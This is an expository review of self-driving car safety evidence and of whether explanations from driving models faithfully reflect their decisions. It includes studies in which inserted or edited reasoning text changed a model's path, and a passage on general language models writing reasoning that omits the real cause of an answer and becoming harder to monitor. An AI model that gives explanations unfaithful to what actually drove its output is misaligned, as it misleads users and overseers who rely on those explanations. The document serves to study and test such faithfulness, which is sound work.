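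Outside reviewers also find that other drivers cause most of Waymo's crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. These accounts also come from Waymo's reports, but Jang's data on where the vehicles made contact support the same conclusion. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles ran into driverless cars about eight times as often as the reverse, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common.

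### What a crash rate leaves out

The published figures combine many versions of Waymo's software. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, the number would rise from about 2.7 to 5.4 a week at 4 million miles a week, and a statistical test would probably detect the change within four weeks. If an update doubled only the rate of serious-injury crashes, from about 1 in 90 million miles to 1 in 45 million, detecting the change would take nearly five years, and the company would have replaced the software many times by then.

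Waymo therefore decides whether a new version is safe enough by testing it before release and making a safety case, a structured argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk. It uses crash rates only afterwards, to check whether that process worked. So even the company with the best record relies on evidence about its software that crash rates don't provide.

Results from one place may not apply to another. None of Waymo's five cities gets much snow, and the comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo points out that its results held up as it expanded. Over its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, it had 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. But a new city provides little evidence about rarer outcomes at first. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta because it had none, while human drivers would have had about two over the same distance. Cars no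 safer than those drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none.

An average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose 3 of the 93 expected crashes with pedestrians would have involved wheelchair users. If 6 of Waymo's 7 actual crashes with pedestrians involved wheelchair users, its cars would be twice as dangerous to them as human drivers, and the total would still be 93% lower. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the published totals don't rule it out. Early evidence was limited even for cyclists as a whole. IIHS found three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, but the uncertainty interval ran from 62% lower to more than three times as high.

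Waymo's count misses some harm because, to match police data, it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a motorway that it was not cleared to use, and it stopped in a lane. According to Understanding AI, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The comparison would exclude this crash both because it was on a motorway and because, as the article describes it, neither vehicle touched the Waymo.

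Finally, a crash rate doesn't identify the cause of a new kind of failure. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) mentions that Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars because faulty software made them drive into chains and gates. Few human drivers make this mistake repeatedly, but a fleet could keep making it while its crash rate stayed far below the human average.

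### What each side has to concede

The case that tested performance is enough depends on companies disclosing their data. CBS News reports that Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in Austin between mid-2025 and January 2026, but without their mileage nobody outside the company can tell whether that is many or few. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Companies also redact parts of their crash descriptions. Zerilli and colleagues themselves want independent reviews and regular monitoring where the stakes are high, and both require this kind of data.

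An unexplained decision is not in itself evidence of danger. Outsiders can't inspect Waymo's planner, but the company estimates that its cars have had about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Independent researchers found a similar percentage reduction. A regulator that banned such cars until someone could explain all their decisions would have to justify the additional injuries. But someone hurt in one of the cars' 183 injury crashes can't learn from the low crash rate whether the car was at fault.

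## Whether an explanation reports what caused the decision

Someone hurt by a self-driving car may want to know why it made a particular decision. A faithful explanation gives the actual cause, which is harder than giving a plausible one. Suppose a car brakes near a cyclist and a parked van. Most people would accept "slowing for the cyclist" as the explanation, even if the software braked because it misclassified the van's shadow as a pedestrian. To know whether the explanation is faithful, someone has to test it against the software.

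Engineers can explain a decision by splitting a planner's score into its terms, by rerunning the scene with one thing changed, by highlighting the parts of the image that mattered, or by having the model write its reasons.

### Splitting a planner's score

A hand-written planner that adds up penalties is the easiest to explain. Suppose the car behind the cyclist treats an injury as equal to 100 million seconds of delay. Following her carries a penalty of 30 seconds for delay and 10 for risk, or 40. Crossing the line carries 2 for delay and 40 for risk, or 42. The car follows her, and the explanation is that crossing would save 28 seconds of delay but add risk equal to 30. The planner used exactly these numbers to choose, so the explanation is faithful to the planner.

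The answer depends on which alternative the person asks about. Compared with squeezing past, following adds 30 seconds of delay but avoids risk worth 190 seconds, so it is clearly better. Compared with crossing, it is better by only 2 seconds. "The car stayed behind because of the risk" is true in both cases, but it leaves out that a slightly longer delay would have made the car cross.

The split is also exact only if the score is a plain sum. Suppose crossing quadruples the chance of a collision and, because the car passes faster, also doubles the harm. The penalty for risk then rises from 10 to 80. The higher chance alone would add 30 and the greater harm 10, but together they add 70. The remaining 30 comes from the two factors combined, so any rule for dividing it between them is a convention.

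Even an exact split covers only the options that the planner scored. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner discards paths above a maximum risk before it compares the rest, so the scores can't explain why it discarded a path. The split also doesn't show where the scores came from. If the perception system detected an oncoming car that wasn't there, the split would correctly attribute the decision to risk but wouldn't reveal the detection error.

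### Rerunning the scene with one thing changed

Engineers can test what caused a decision by rerunning the software on recorded sensor data, even if the software is a neural network that nobody can interpret. They first replay the scene unaltered, with the same software version and random numbers, to check that the software makes the same decision. Then they change one feature, such as making the solid centre line broken, and run the software again. If it now decides to cross the line, the solid line was one of the reasons the car stayed behind.

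In a modular car, comparing two runs can also show where a failure began. *ROCAS* (2024) describes a program that compares the messages passed between modules in each run. The two runs should be nearly the same for the first few seconds, so the program treats any differences in that period as noise. It then finds when each module's messages start to differ by more than this noise, and identifies the module that deviated first as responsible for the accident. An end-to-end network may have no such messages to compare.

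The method can miss a cause when either of two causes would be enough on its own. Suppose a car stops at a red light while a pedestrian is crossing. If the engineers remove the pedestrian, the car still stops for the light, and if they turn the light green, it still stops for the pedestrian. Changing one thing at a time would suggest that neither mattered. The engineers would have to change both at once, and with ten possible causes there are 45 pairs to try.

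Edited images can also mislead the software. For their tests on driving VLAs, Manalu and colleagues had five people rate three programs that erase objects from photographs. The best program scored 4.61 out of 5 on average. The researchers still had to discard some scenes, including any where a vehicle had been erased but the red glare of its tail lights remained. A network might still brake because of the glare, and a tester would then wrongly conclude that the vehicle hadn't mattered.

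Recorded data can show only what the car would have decided next. If the car had crossed the line, its cameras would have recorded a different scene a second later, and the cyclist might have reacted. Engineers need a simulator and assumptions about how other people behave to work out what would have happened after that.

### Highlighting parts of the image

A highlighting method produces a map of the camera image in which the areas that most affected the output are brightest. One version calculates how much the planned path would shift if each pixel became slightly brighter. Another covers one patch of the image at a time and measures the shift.

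In 2017 Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA tested such a map on a network that steered a car from camera images. When they moved the highlighted objects sideways in the image, the steering changed almost as much as when they moved the whole image. Moving everything else had a much smaller effect. These results gave the map some support, because rerunning the network on the altered images tested whether the highlighted areas affected the steering.

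Without such a check, a map can mislead. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers. Some popular methods produced almost the same maps as before, so those maps could not have shown what the network had learned. Methods based on tiny changes can also fail when a network already detects a cyclist with full confidence. Making one of her pixels brighter then changes nothing, so she may appear unimportant even though the car would speed up if she vanished.

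A map also shows where the network was sensitive, but not why. The cyclist might be bright on the map whether the car stays behind her or squeezes past. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) of NVIDIA say such maps approximate a system's reasoning instead of exposing it. They see the written reasons of a driving VLA as a fundamental change, because the model produces them along with the path.

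### Reasons written by the model

A written explanation can state a decision and its cause in words anyone understands, unlike a map or a list of scores. But the text may look like reasoning even if a separate planner chose the action, which Tang and colleagues identify as the main risk of models that describe a scene before acting.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional from faithful reasoning. Reasoning is functional if it improves the model's driving, and faithful if it reflects how the model actually chose its action. A model can have one without the other. For example, writing a sentence might improve the car's path only because it gives the network more steps of computation, whatever the words are.

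The same doubt applies to general-purpose AI agents, which often write out their reasoning before they answer or act. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) describes two tests for language models, which cut the reasoning short or insert an error and check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model may not have relied on that text. Also in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged sample questions so that the right answer was always "(A)". Models then chose "(A)" more often for new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. The problem remains in newer models. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. An agent on a long task may need to write down intermediate results so that it can build on them later. A driving VLA planning the next six seconds may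 need the sentence it writes much less, because it still has the camera images.

### Editing the reasons

Manalu and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, adapted these tests to four driving VLAs: Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo 1.5, and the research models AutoVLA and ORION. They let each model write its reasons, edited the text, and had the model produce a path from the edited text, keeping the images and random numbers the same. They tested AutoVLA and the Alpamayo models on 349 real driving events, and tested ORION and AutoVLA on 799 scenes from another dataset.

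Any change of wording might shift the path a little, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also had each model produce a path from a harmless paraphrase, and subtracted that shift from the shift caused by the edit. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average shift in metres, over all points on the path:

| Change | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
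|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Rewrite it with a different decision | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Negate the decision | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

Deleting the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. For ORION, a rewritten decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on the other dataset. Alpamayo-R1 responded clearly to only one of the three changes of meaning, while Alpamayo 1.5 responded to all three but hardly at all to deletion.

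Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link between reasons and behaviour is weak, because changing the text's meaning had at most 19% of the effect of blanking the same model's cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since a car without cameras has almost no information about the road. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by about 2.1 metres on average, which could make a car stop on a crossing instead of before it.

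In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) draw a different conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5 from similar results. They replaced the models' written reasons in CARLA, an open driving simulator. As a check, they first reinserted each model's own text, and the path stayed exactly the same in all 24 experiments. They then inserted text about a car or a pedestrian ahead while Alpamayo 1.5 drove down an empty street. With the car text, it planned to travel 0.39 metres less over the next two seconds. They repeated the false text at every step, so the small reductions added up, and after 5.9 seconds the car was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been.

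Text that told the model to accelerate had a smaller effect in the other direction. On another empty road, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck because it hallucinated obstacles such as speed bumps and animals, and it did not finish the route in any of four attempts. With the text about accelerating, it finished every time. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe its reasoning as strongly causal. Their disagreement with the KAIST researchers is largely about what to compare the effect with. In both studies, the content of the text affected the path, and the effect was weaker for Alpamayo-R1.

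The CARLA simulator probably exaggerated the effect. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real camera images, so the model may have relied more on the text because the simulated images looked unfamiliar. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper bounds.

Nguyen and colleagues also agree with the KAIST team about ORION. *ORION* (2025) claimed that the model's path follows its reasoning and called this "surprising interpretability". Nguyen and colleagues took a text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it at every step of a run on an empty road. It shortened the planned path at 82% of the steps, by 0.44 metres on average. The same words shuffled into nonsense had almost the same effect, and repeating the word "depicts" shortened the path by 0.85 metres. ORION's text therefore affects its path, but not through its meaning, so it is of little use as an explanation of what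 the car does.

A path that follows the text is not necessarily safer. When Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and gave Alpamayo 1.5 false text saying the road was clear, it hit her in all four trials. With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, it hit her in three of four. Without the false text, it always stopped. It also stopped for a car blocking the lane regardless of the text, presumably because the car was so conspicuous. Four trials per condition are few, and the simulator's unfamiliar images may again have played a part, but the results show how a mistaken sentence could cause a crash.

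### Whether the path comes from the text

Manalu and colleagues write that all four models compute the path from the text they have just written. According to Priyadershi and Frtunikj, Alpamayo's text and path may instead both depend on the same earlier processing, with neither controlling the other. Both claims can be true, although they seem to conflict.

For images o, a text z and a path a, the model's probabilities have the form

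P(z and a, given o) = P(z, given o) × P(a, given z and o)

The software writes the text before it computes the path, and the last term allows the path to depend on both the text and the images. If the network has learned to ignore the text, that term reduces to P(a, given o). The text and the path then depend on the images separately, even though the software still produces the text first. At the other extreme, the network could ignore the images once it has written the text, so that they affect the path only through the words. The diagram of the model is the same in both cases, so only a test can show how much the path depends on the text.

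Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran a test that could not separate the two routes. They added noise, fog or changes in brightness to the camera images of 1,996 recorded drives and gave them to Alpamayo-R1. Using eight kinds of disturbance gave them 15,968 comparisons with the undisturbed images. The path moved by an average of 4.1 metres when the text stayed the same and 21.8 metres when the text changed. (These figures combine the shifts at all 64 points of the path, so they mean roughly 0.5 and 2.7 metres at a typical point.) But a disturbed image could change both the text and the path directly, without the text affecting the path. The researchers accept that they found a correlation.

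Testing whether the text affects the path requires changing the text while keeping the images the same, as the KAIST and Uber researchers did. In Alpamayo 1.5, the path depends on the meaning of the text as well as on the images, but the text has a weaker and less consistent effect in Alpamayo-R1.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also stopped Alpamayo-R1 from writing more than one token, which is a word or part of a word. The error in its path was about 12% lower when it could write its full text. This suggests that the text helps the model plan its path, though they caution that the limit changed how much the model could write as well as whether it reasoned. In the KAIST study, replacing R1's text with dots moved its path only 0.03 metres more than paraphrasing it did, compared with 0.22 metres for deleting it. Part of the benefit may therefore come from having some text there, rather than from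 what the text means.

An earlier study, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), found an even looser connection between a model's stated reasons and its decisions. It proposes that driving models learn to plan from shortcuts in their text input and write their reasons as a by-product. According to Manalu and colleagues, models in that study planned well without images or written reasoning but did worse without the text input. The paper also tested GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, with false information in its text input. GPT-4o still planned a path based on the false information, but a reader could not have detected this from its description of the scene, which was correct (for instance, a lane in which the car was going straight).

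### When the reasons match the path

Checking whether the car did what its explanation described does not show whether the explanation caused the decision. Nguyen and colleagues scored how often each model's text agreed with its planned speed. ORION's text and speed agreed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and the distance, although its path did not depend on the meaning of its text. Alpamayo 1.5 often scored much lower, such as 13% at 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car, where it had already slowed to a crawl while its text still called for slowing down.

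ORION's text and path can match because both are based on the same image. Similarly, a passenger who says "there's a red light" as the driver brakes is usually right about the cause, but the driver would have braked without hearing it.

Manalu and colleagues found a similar contrast for direction. When AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset and 66 of 74 in the other. The path matched the text in only 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about as often as expected by chance.

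The Alpamayo figures may look worse than they should. The KAIST team judged direction by the sideways position of the path's end, which can be misleading on a bend. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example in which Alpamayo 1.5 planned to nudge left around a rubbish bin. The path ended 6.6 metres right of the car's original heading because the road curved right. Within the lane, however, it moved from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it, as the text described. AutoVLA's left and right paths typically ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests many were turns, where a bend matters less. The KAIST team would need to measure position within the lane to show how much of Alpamayo's poor result is real.

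Their object-removal test avoids this problem, but they report no rates. When they erased the object that a model had named as its reason, the new text never described it as still present. But the path sometimes didn't match the newly stated manoeuvre, and in one example it stayed almost the same although the text had changed from nudging right to nudging left. The models clearly update their descriptions when the scene changes, but a program that only wrote captions would do that too, so these updates don't show that the text explains the driving.

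### Whether the models know what matters in a scene

A faithful explanation can still name a bad reason. If a car braked for a shadow, "I braked for a shadow" is faithful, and engineers can use it to find what to fix. Whether a model can identify which things on the road ought to affect the car is a separate question.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten driving VLAs and three general-purpose models. It sorted the objects in 850 real traffic scenes into three groups. An object is active if removing it over the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. A dormant object, such as a pedestrian at the kerb who might step out, has no effect now but could within half a second. Everything else, such as a van parked well out of the way, is a distractor.

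From these labels they produced 7,285 questions. Some ask what the car would do if the light turned red, and others ask whether a car that went would still have gone if the light had been red. About 83% of the questions have two possible answers and the rest have four, so random guessing would score 45.8%. The best model, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, scored 70.6%. Four driving VLAs scored below chance, including Alpamayo 1.5 at 36.9%.

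A model could understand the scenes and still score below chance, because answers in the wrong format counted as wrong. Training driving VLAs to produce paths may also have made them worse at answering multiple-choice questions. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 34 points below Cosmos-Reason-2, the model its developers built it on.

The driving VLAs were on average 6.8 points more accurate about active objects than about distractors, while the general-purpose models were 6.5 points less accurate. This suggests that driving VLAs too often treat a conspicuous object as a cause. A written explanation from such a model might mention the parked van simply because it was easy to see.

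Chembu and colleagues also asked the models for a path in 1,000 altered scenes, for example with the light red instead of green. Nobody had driven these scenes, so the researchers used software to create the reference paths and checked them for collisions. The models often barely changed their original paths or changed them far too much. Accuracy on the questions barely correlated with path accuracy in the original scenes (r = −0.1). UniDrive-VLA had the smallest path error but ranked seventh on the questions.

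The correlation compares models with one another, so it doesn't show whether any one model uses its reasoning to drive. To test this directly, Chembu and colleagues replaced the reasoning of several models with texts that called for incompatible behaviour. The new texts didn't change Alpamayo 1.5's path, whichever inputs were hidden, and didn't change the path of another model, OpenREAD, as long as it could see the road. But they tested only one scene, while the KAIST and Uber studies covered many more and found that Alpamayo 1.5 does respond to what its text means. The single scene therefore shows only that the model can ignore its reasoning.

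The labels also contain some errors, but too few to explain the low scores. A language model drafted the labels, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the drafts. A later check of 365 questions found an error rate of 0.8%.

### Training a model to mean what it writes

Developers can try to strengthen the link between explanation and decision during training. Foutter and colleagues first asked whether ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens it without further changes. They compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 driving scenes, one trained only by imitation and one also trained with reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each matched the scene.

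Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the reasons stayed the same or became worse. The path's sideways position improved most reliably when the annotator preferred the new text, but it also improved in some scenes where she preferred the old one. Better driving is therefore weak evidence of better reasons. The researchers call the connection inconclusive because they had only 200 scenes, split into several groups.

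Their remedy is a second model, which they call Pinocchio, that grades consistency during training. The driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, and then produces a path. Pinocchio checks five links:

- the images and the description;
- the description and the justification;
- the justification and the decision;
- the decision and the path;
- the justification and the path.

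The last check is meant to catch a model that writes a decision to fit the path without using its own justification. The researchers call a text consistent only if it passes all five checks. If each check had an independent 95% chance of success, about 77% of texts would pass all five.

Training with this reward improved their measure of faithfulness by 4% compared with an existing method that rewards agreement between reasons and actions, and by 18% compared with training only for accurate paths. The model drove about as well as the others. In artificially altered images of rare situations, it also responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model when the relevant feature changed. One appropriate response would be to change lanes for a fallen tree but go straight when the tree is removed from the image.

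The training directly rewarded consistency, so the gain in faithfulness is less convincing than the improvement in responsiveness. Foutter and colleagues prove that any model whose path truly comes from its reasons will pass the five checks. They point out that a model could also pass by writing a perfectly consistent account while computing the path another way. A company that trained its cars like this would still have to edit the reasons and see whether the path changed.

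### Checking reasons while the car drives

Even an unfaithful text could serve as a warning if it disagrees with the path. Yu and colleagues tested this idea on 150 texts and paths that Alpamayo 1.5 produced in simulations built from real drives. Two of the researchers judged the texts without seeing the paths, and one of them did most of the labelling. They counted a text as reliable if it matched the scene, proposed something safe and made sense.

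A third of the texts failed. In 43 of the 50 failures, the text relied on something the images didn't support, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. Of the 75 texts about staying in lane, 61 were reliable, compared with only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes. Explanations were therefore least reliable for lane changes, such as moving out to pass, which people are more likely to question.

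Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 came with a path that didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched their text. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, although most mismatched paths were safe.

Yu and colleagues then built monitors to find mismatches automatically. The simplest converted the text and the path into manoeuvres from a fixed list and compared them. It found 9 of the 26 mismatches and raised 13 false alarms. They also gave the text and the path's coordinates to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which found 18 mismatches with 15 false alarms. When they added the car's position relative to the lane, the model found 21 with 4 false alarms, because it no longer mistook a bend in the road for a lane change.

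The same monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. A conventional monitor that watched for road users within two seconds' reach flagged 4 unsafe paths and 33 safe ones. The first monitor flagged 7 of another 15 unsafe cases that the researchers picked from hazardous scenes. Alpamayo plans ten times a second, so even a false alarm rate of 1% would produce a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

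These results also depend on people having first removed the unreliable texts, which nobody can do in a moving car. The monitor will raise a false alarm if the text is wrong but the path is right, and will miss the error if both are based on the same mistake.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose a different warning sign, a sudden change in the text. With mild camera noise, checking for changes in the text detected 79% of large shifts in the path, with false alarms in 4% of the other cases. With heavy noise it detected only 63%, with false alarms in 27%. The test compared each disturbed image with a clean copy, which a car in fog doesn't have. They suggest comparing the text from one moment to the next instead, but have not yet tested this. The wording itself gave no warning, because the model wrote just as confidently that the lane was clear when the image was corrupted as when it was clean.

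### What weak coupling does not prove

Even if changing the stated reasons barely changes the car's path, the original reasons may still be true. For example, ORION's explanation that the car is stopping for a red light might be correct because the light caused both the explanation and the stop. But nobody can rely on the explanation without another check, such as rerunning the scene with a green light.

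The model may still use its text even if editing the text doesn't change its decision. Suppose it brakes if either the image or the text indicates a pedestrian. While she is visible in the image, removing her from the text has no effect, but text that mentions her would make the car brake on an empty road. This is the problem of two sufficient causes again. Testers can partly avoid it by adding a false obstacle to the text when the road is empty, as well as removing a real one, as Nguyen and colleagues did.

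Weak coupling is also little evidence of how safely a car drives. It can protect people, since a car that ignores its text won't hit a pedestrian because of a mistaken sentence. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because the more closely the path follows the text, the more a false statement can affect the driving. They suggest a possible compromise in which the text influences the path but has a limited effect on safety-critical decisions.

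These studies tested public models, mostly on recorded data or in simulators, so they don't show how the software in Waymo's or Tesla's cars behaves. If either company offered written reasons for its cars' decisions, outsiders would need to be able to edit those reasons and rerun the software to see whether the decisions changed before relying on the explanations.

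## Whether explanations help passengers and other road users

A faithful explanation may not help the person who receives it, or may help in one way but not another. A passenger may like hearing why the car braked because it reassures her. Her trust, or willingness to rely on the car, may rise whether or not the car is reliable. She may understand a decision and still think it was a bad one. If she is supervising the car, the most important outcome is that she takes over in time. Most experiments measure liking and trust, which requires only a questionnaire.

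### Messages to a driver who is still steering

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) describe an early experiment in which 64 university students drove a 12 km course in a simulator. The car braked by itself for hazards such as a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, a voice told one group what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another group why ("Obstacle ahead") and a third group both. The fourth group heard nothing.

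Students who heard a reason accepted the system more, scoring about 6.1 out of 10 compared with 5.3 for those who heard none, based on the published totals. The evidence on safety is weaker. Of six driving measures, including collisions and speeding, only one differed between the groups. Students who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard both messages. Even if the messages had no effect, there would be about a 6% chance that at least one of six independent measures differed this much.

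Koo and colleagues also report that drivers who heard both messages felt worst but drove most safely, so preference and safety may conflict. The figures on feelings are hard to interpret, however, because higher scores are supposed to mean better feelings, and the researchers report a higher score for this group than for the drivers they describe as happiest.

Later studies of supervised cars often measure only what people prefer. In one simulator experiment, 23 people preferred advance notice and a spoken explanation to the usual ways of handing back control, but this doesn't show that they took over faster or better. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes an online study in which 206 licensed drivers looked at AI-generated images of traffic and chose an action, such as taking control. Their choices show what they think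 they would do, but don't show whether they would take over in time.

### Why these results carry over poorly to driverless cars

The students in Koo's study were steering, so a badly worded message could distract them or make them rely too much on the car. A robotaxi passenger may be reading in the back seat, and the most she can do is ask the car to stop. A message that prepares a driver to take over doesn't help her, but it can't distract her from driving either.

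Too much trust also has different consequences for drivers and robotaxi passengers. A driver who trusts driver assistance too much may stop watching the road. A robotaxi passenger who looks away doesn't make a crash more likely, but too much trust might make her careless about her seat belt. Too little trust could lead her to stop the car somewhere dangerous, such as a motorway lane.

### When to explain, and in what words

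Passengers don't want an explanation for everything. In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked 18 people, mostly students, to watch 38 short driving videos online, without explanations, and imagine that they were passengers. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how much each scene needed an explanation, and the scenes' average ratings ranged from 2.3 to 8.2. Participants tended to agree about near-crashes but disagreed about ordinary driving, such as a car gradually speeding up. Still, whether a scene was a near-crash accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ratings (r = 0.18).

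According to Shen and colleagues, earlier research found that people trust a car more if it explains an action beforehand rather than afterwards. Explaining beforehand is hardest in the near-crashes that people most want explained, because the car may have to act before it can finish explaining.

Explanations can also be a nuisance. *When2Talk* (2026) is about when a car should speak at once, wait or stay silent. In its questionnaire, passengers report whether the car interrupted what they were doing, separately from whether they trusted its decision to speak and whether its message helped them understand.

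Shen and colleagues compared "I'll slow down" with "The car is about to slow down", each with and without a reason, and found no format that people preferred across all scenes. In *X-Blocks*, Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed explanations that people had written for a large collection of driving videos. They used language models to sort the explanations into 32 types of situation, matching human labels 91% of the time. The explanations used a small number of sentence patterns, but their verbs and causal phrases varied with the situation. Zadeh and colleagues expect that cars could earn more trust by following these patterns, but an analysis of texts can't show how passengers would react.

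The review *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) reports that contrastive explanations, which give the reason a car did one thing instead of another, improve understanding the most.

### How specific an explanation should be

More detail gives passengers more chances to notice a mistake. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, tested this with 39 people, who took three rides of about four minutes in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. The car drove safely each time and explained itself aloud. On one ride it spoke vaguely, calling every car, motorbike and bicycle a "vehicle" and every traffic light a "traffic sign". On the other two it gave details, some of which were wrong. It might call a pedestrian a cyclist, for instance. After each ride, participants rated their feelings from 1 to 7:

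| Explanations | Wrong explanations | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Wanted to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Too vague to show errors | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, few errors | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, many errors | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Explanations with frequent errors made people feel more anxious and less safe. According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations also made people feel less safe, but the results show no significant difference between vague explanations and specific ones with few errors. A company whose cars often misidentify things could therefore keep its passengers calm by giving them vague explanations.

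The car gave explanations on all three rides, so the experiment can't show whether passengers would have felt better or worse without them. The wish to take over also means something different in a robotaxi, where the passenger can't act on it. Participants in this experiment had no control over the car either.

### When the explanation is wrong

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test online. They showed 232 people, with an average age of 24, simulated driving videos of 10 to 30 seconds. Each person watched three versions of nine scenes. The car drove identically in all three versions of a scene, but the explanation changed. For example, the first version might correctly explain that the car was braking for a pedestrian. The second might give the reason as a cyclist, and the third might state that the car was merging right because of a cyclist.

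| Average response | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

A wrong reason alone lowered confidence in the car's driving by about 1.5 points. When the car also misdescribed its action, confidence fell by almost half a point more if acting on that description would have caused a crash. The effects may be smaller in a real car, because these participants could compare correct and incorrect versions of the same scene.

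This loss of confidence may be justified, even though the driving was the same. A passenger who hears a pedestrian described as a cyclist learns what the car may fail to recognise, and in a real car the same error could affect how it predicts the pedestrian's movements. A wrong sentence is weaker evidence of danger if the meaning of the text has little influence on the driving, as with ORION, but passengers can't tell which kind of system they are in.

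No published driving experiment appears to have shown that a plausible but wrong explanation raises passengers' trust. This is weak reassurance, because passengers in these two experiments could see the errors through the windscreen. Kaufman and colleagues cite research on other AI systems in which non-expert users tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system. A driving experiment could test this by having the car claim that it slowed for a cyclist hidden behind a van when there was no cyclist, then comparing passengers' trust with their trust in a silent car.

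### Whether trust matches reliability

People expect explanations to increase their trust. In the survey in *What's Happening* (2025), 27 of 30 participants believed they would trust a self-driving car significantly more if it could explain its actions. Measured effects are less consistent. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) found only partial support for the idea that explanations designed to improve awareness of the situation increase trust.

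Experiments in real vehicles can be hard to interpret too. In one, 25 people rode in a slow automated pod around an indoor arena, with displays ranging from a simple journey tracker to hazards highlighted across the windscreen. Their trust rose during the trial, but a safe ride might have raised it without any display. Some felt motion sick with the more elaborate displays, and some doubted they would want the information all the time.

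Explanations could raise people's trust in a car without helping them judge it correctly. Suppose passengers rate their trust in a safe car at 5 out of 10 and in a dangerous one at 4. If explanations raise these ratings to 7 and 6, passengers trust both cars more but distinguish between them no better. To test whether trust matches reliability, researchers would have to vary how safely the car drives. Both Kaufman et al. and Omeiza et al. deliberately kept the driving safe, so their experiments can't test this.

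Riders can't learn much about safety from their own trips either. At the rates in Waymo's comparison, a rider who took a hundred five-mile trips would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being in an injury crash in a Waymo, and about a 1 in 530 chance at the human rate. She would almost certainly see no injury crash in either case, so published crash rates are a much better guide to whether to ride than any information the car gives her during the trip.

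### What robotaxi riders want to know

For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people who had used robotaxis in Chinese cities, and took 22 rides themselves. The interviewees were 19 to 29 years old and had taken anywhere from one ride to more than a hundred. They liked seeing the route on a screen and knowing that the car wouldn't take a detour to raise the fare.

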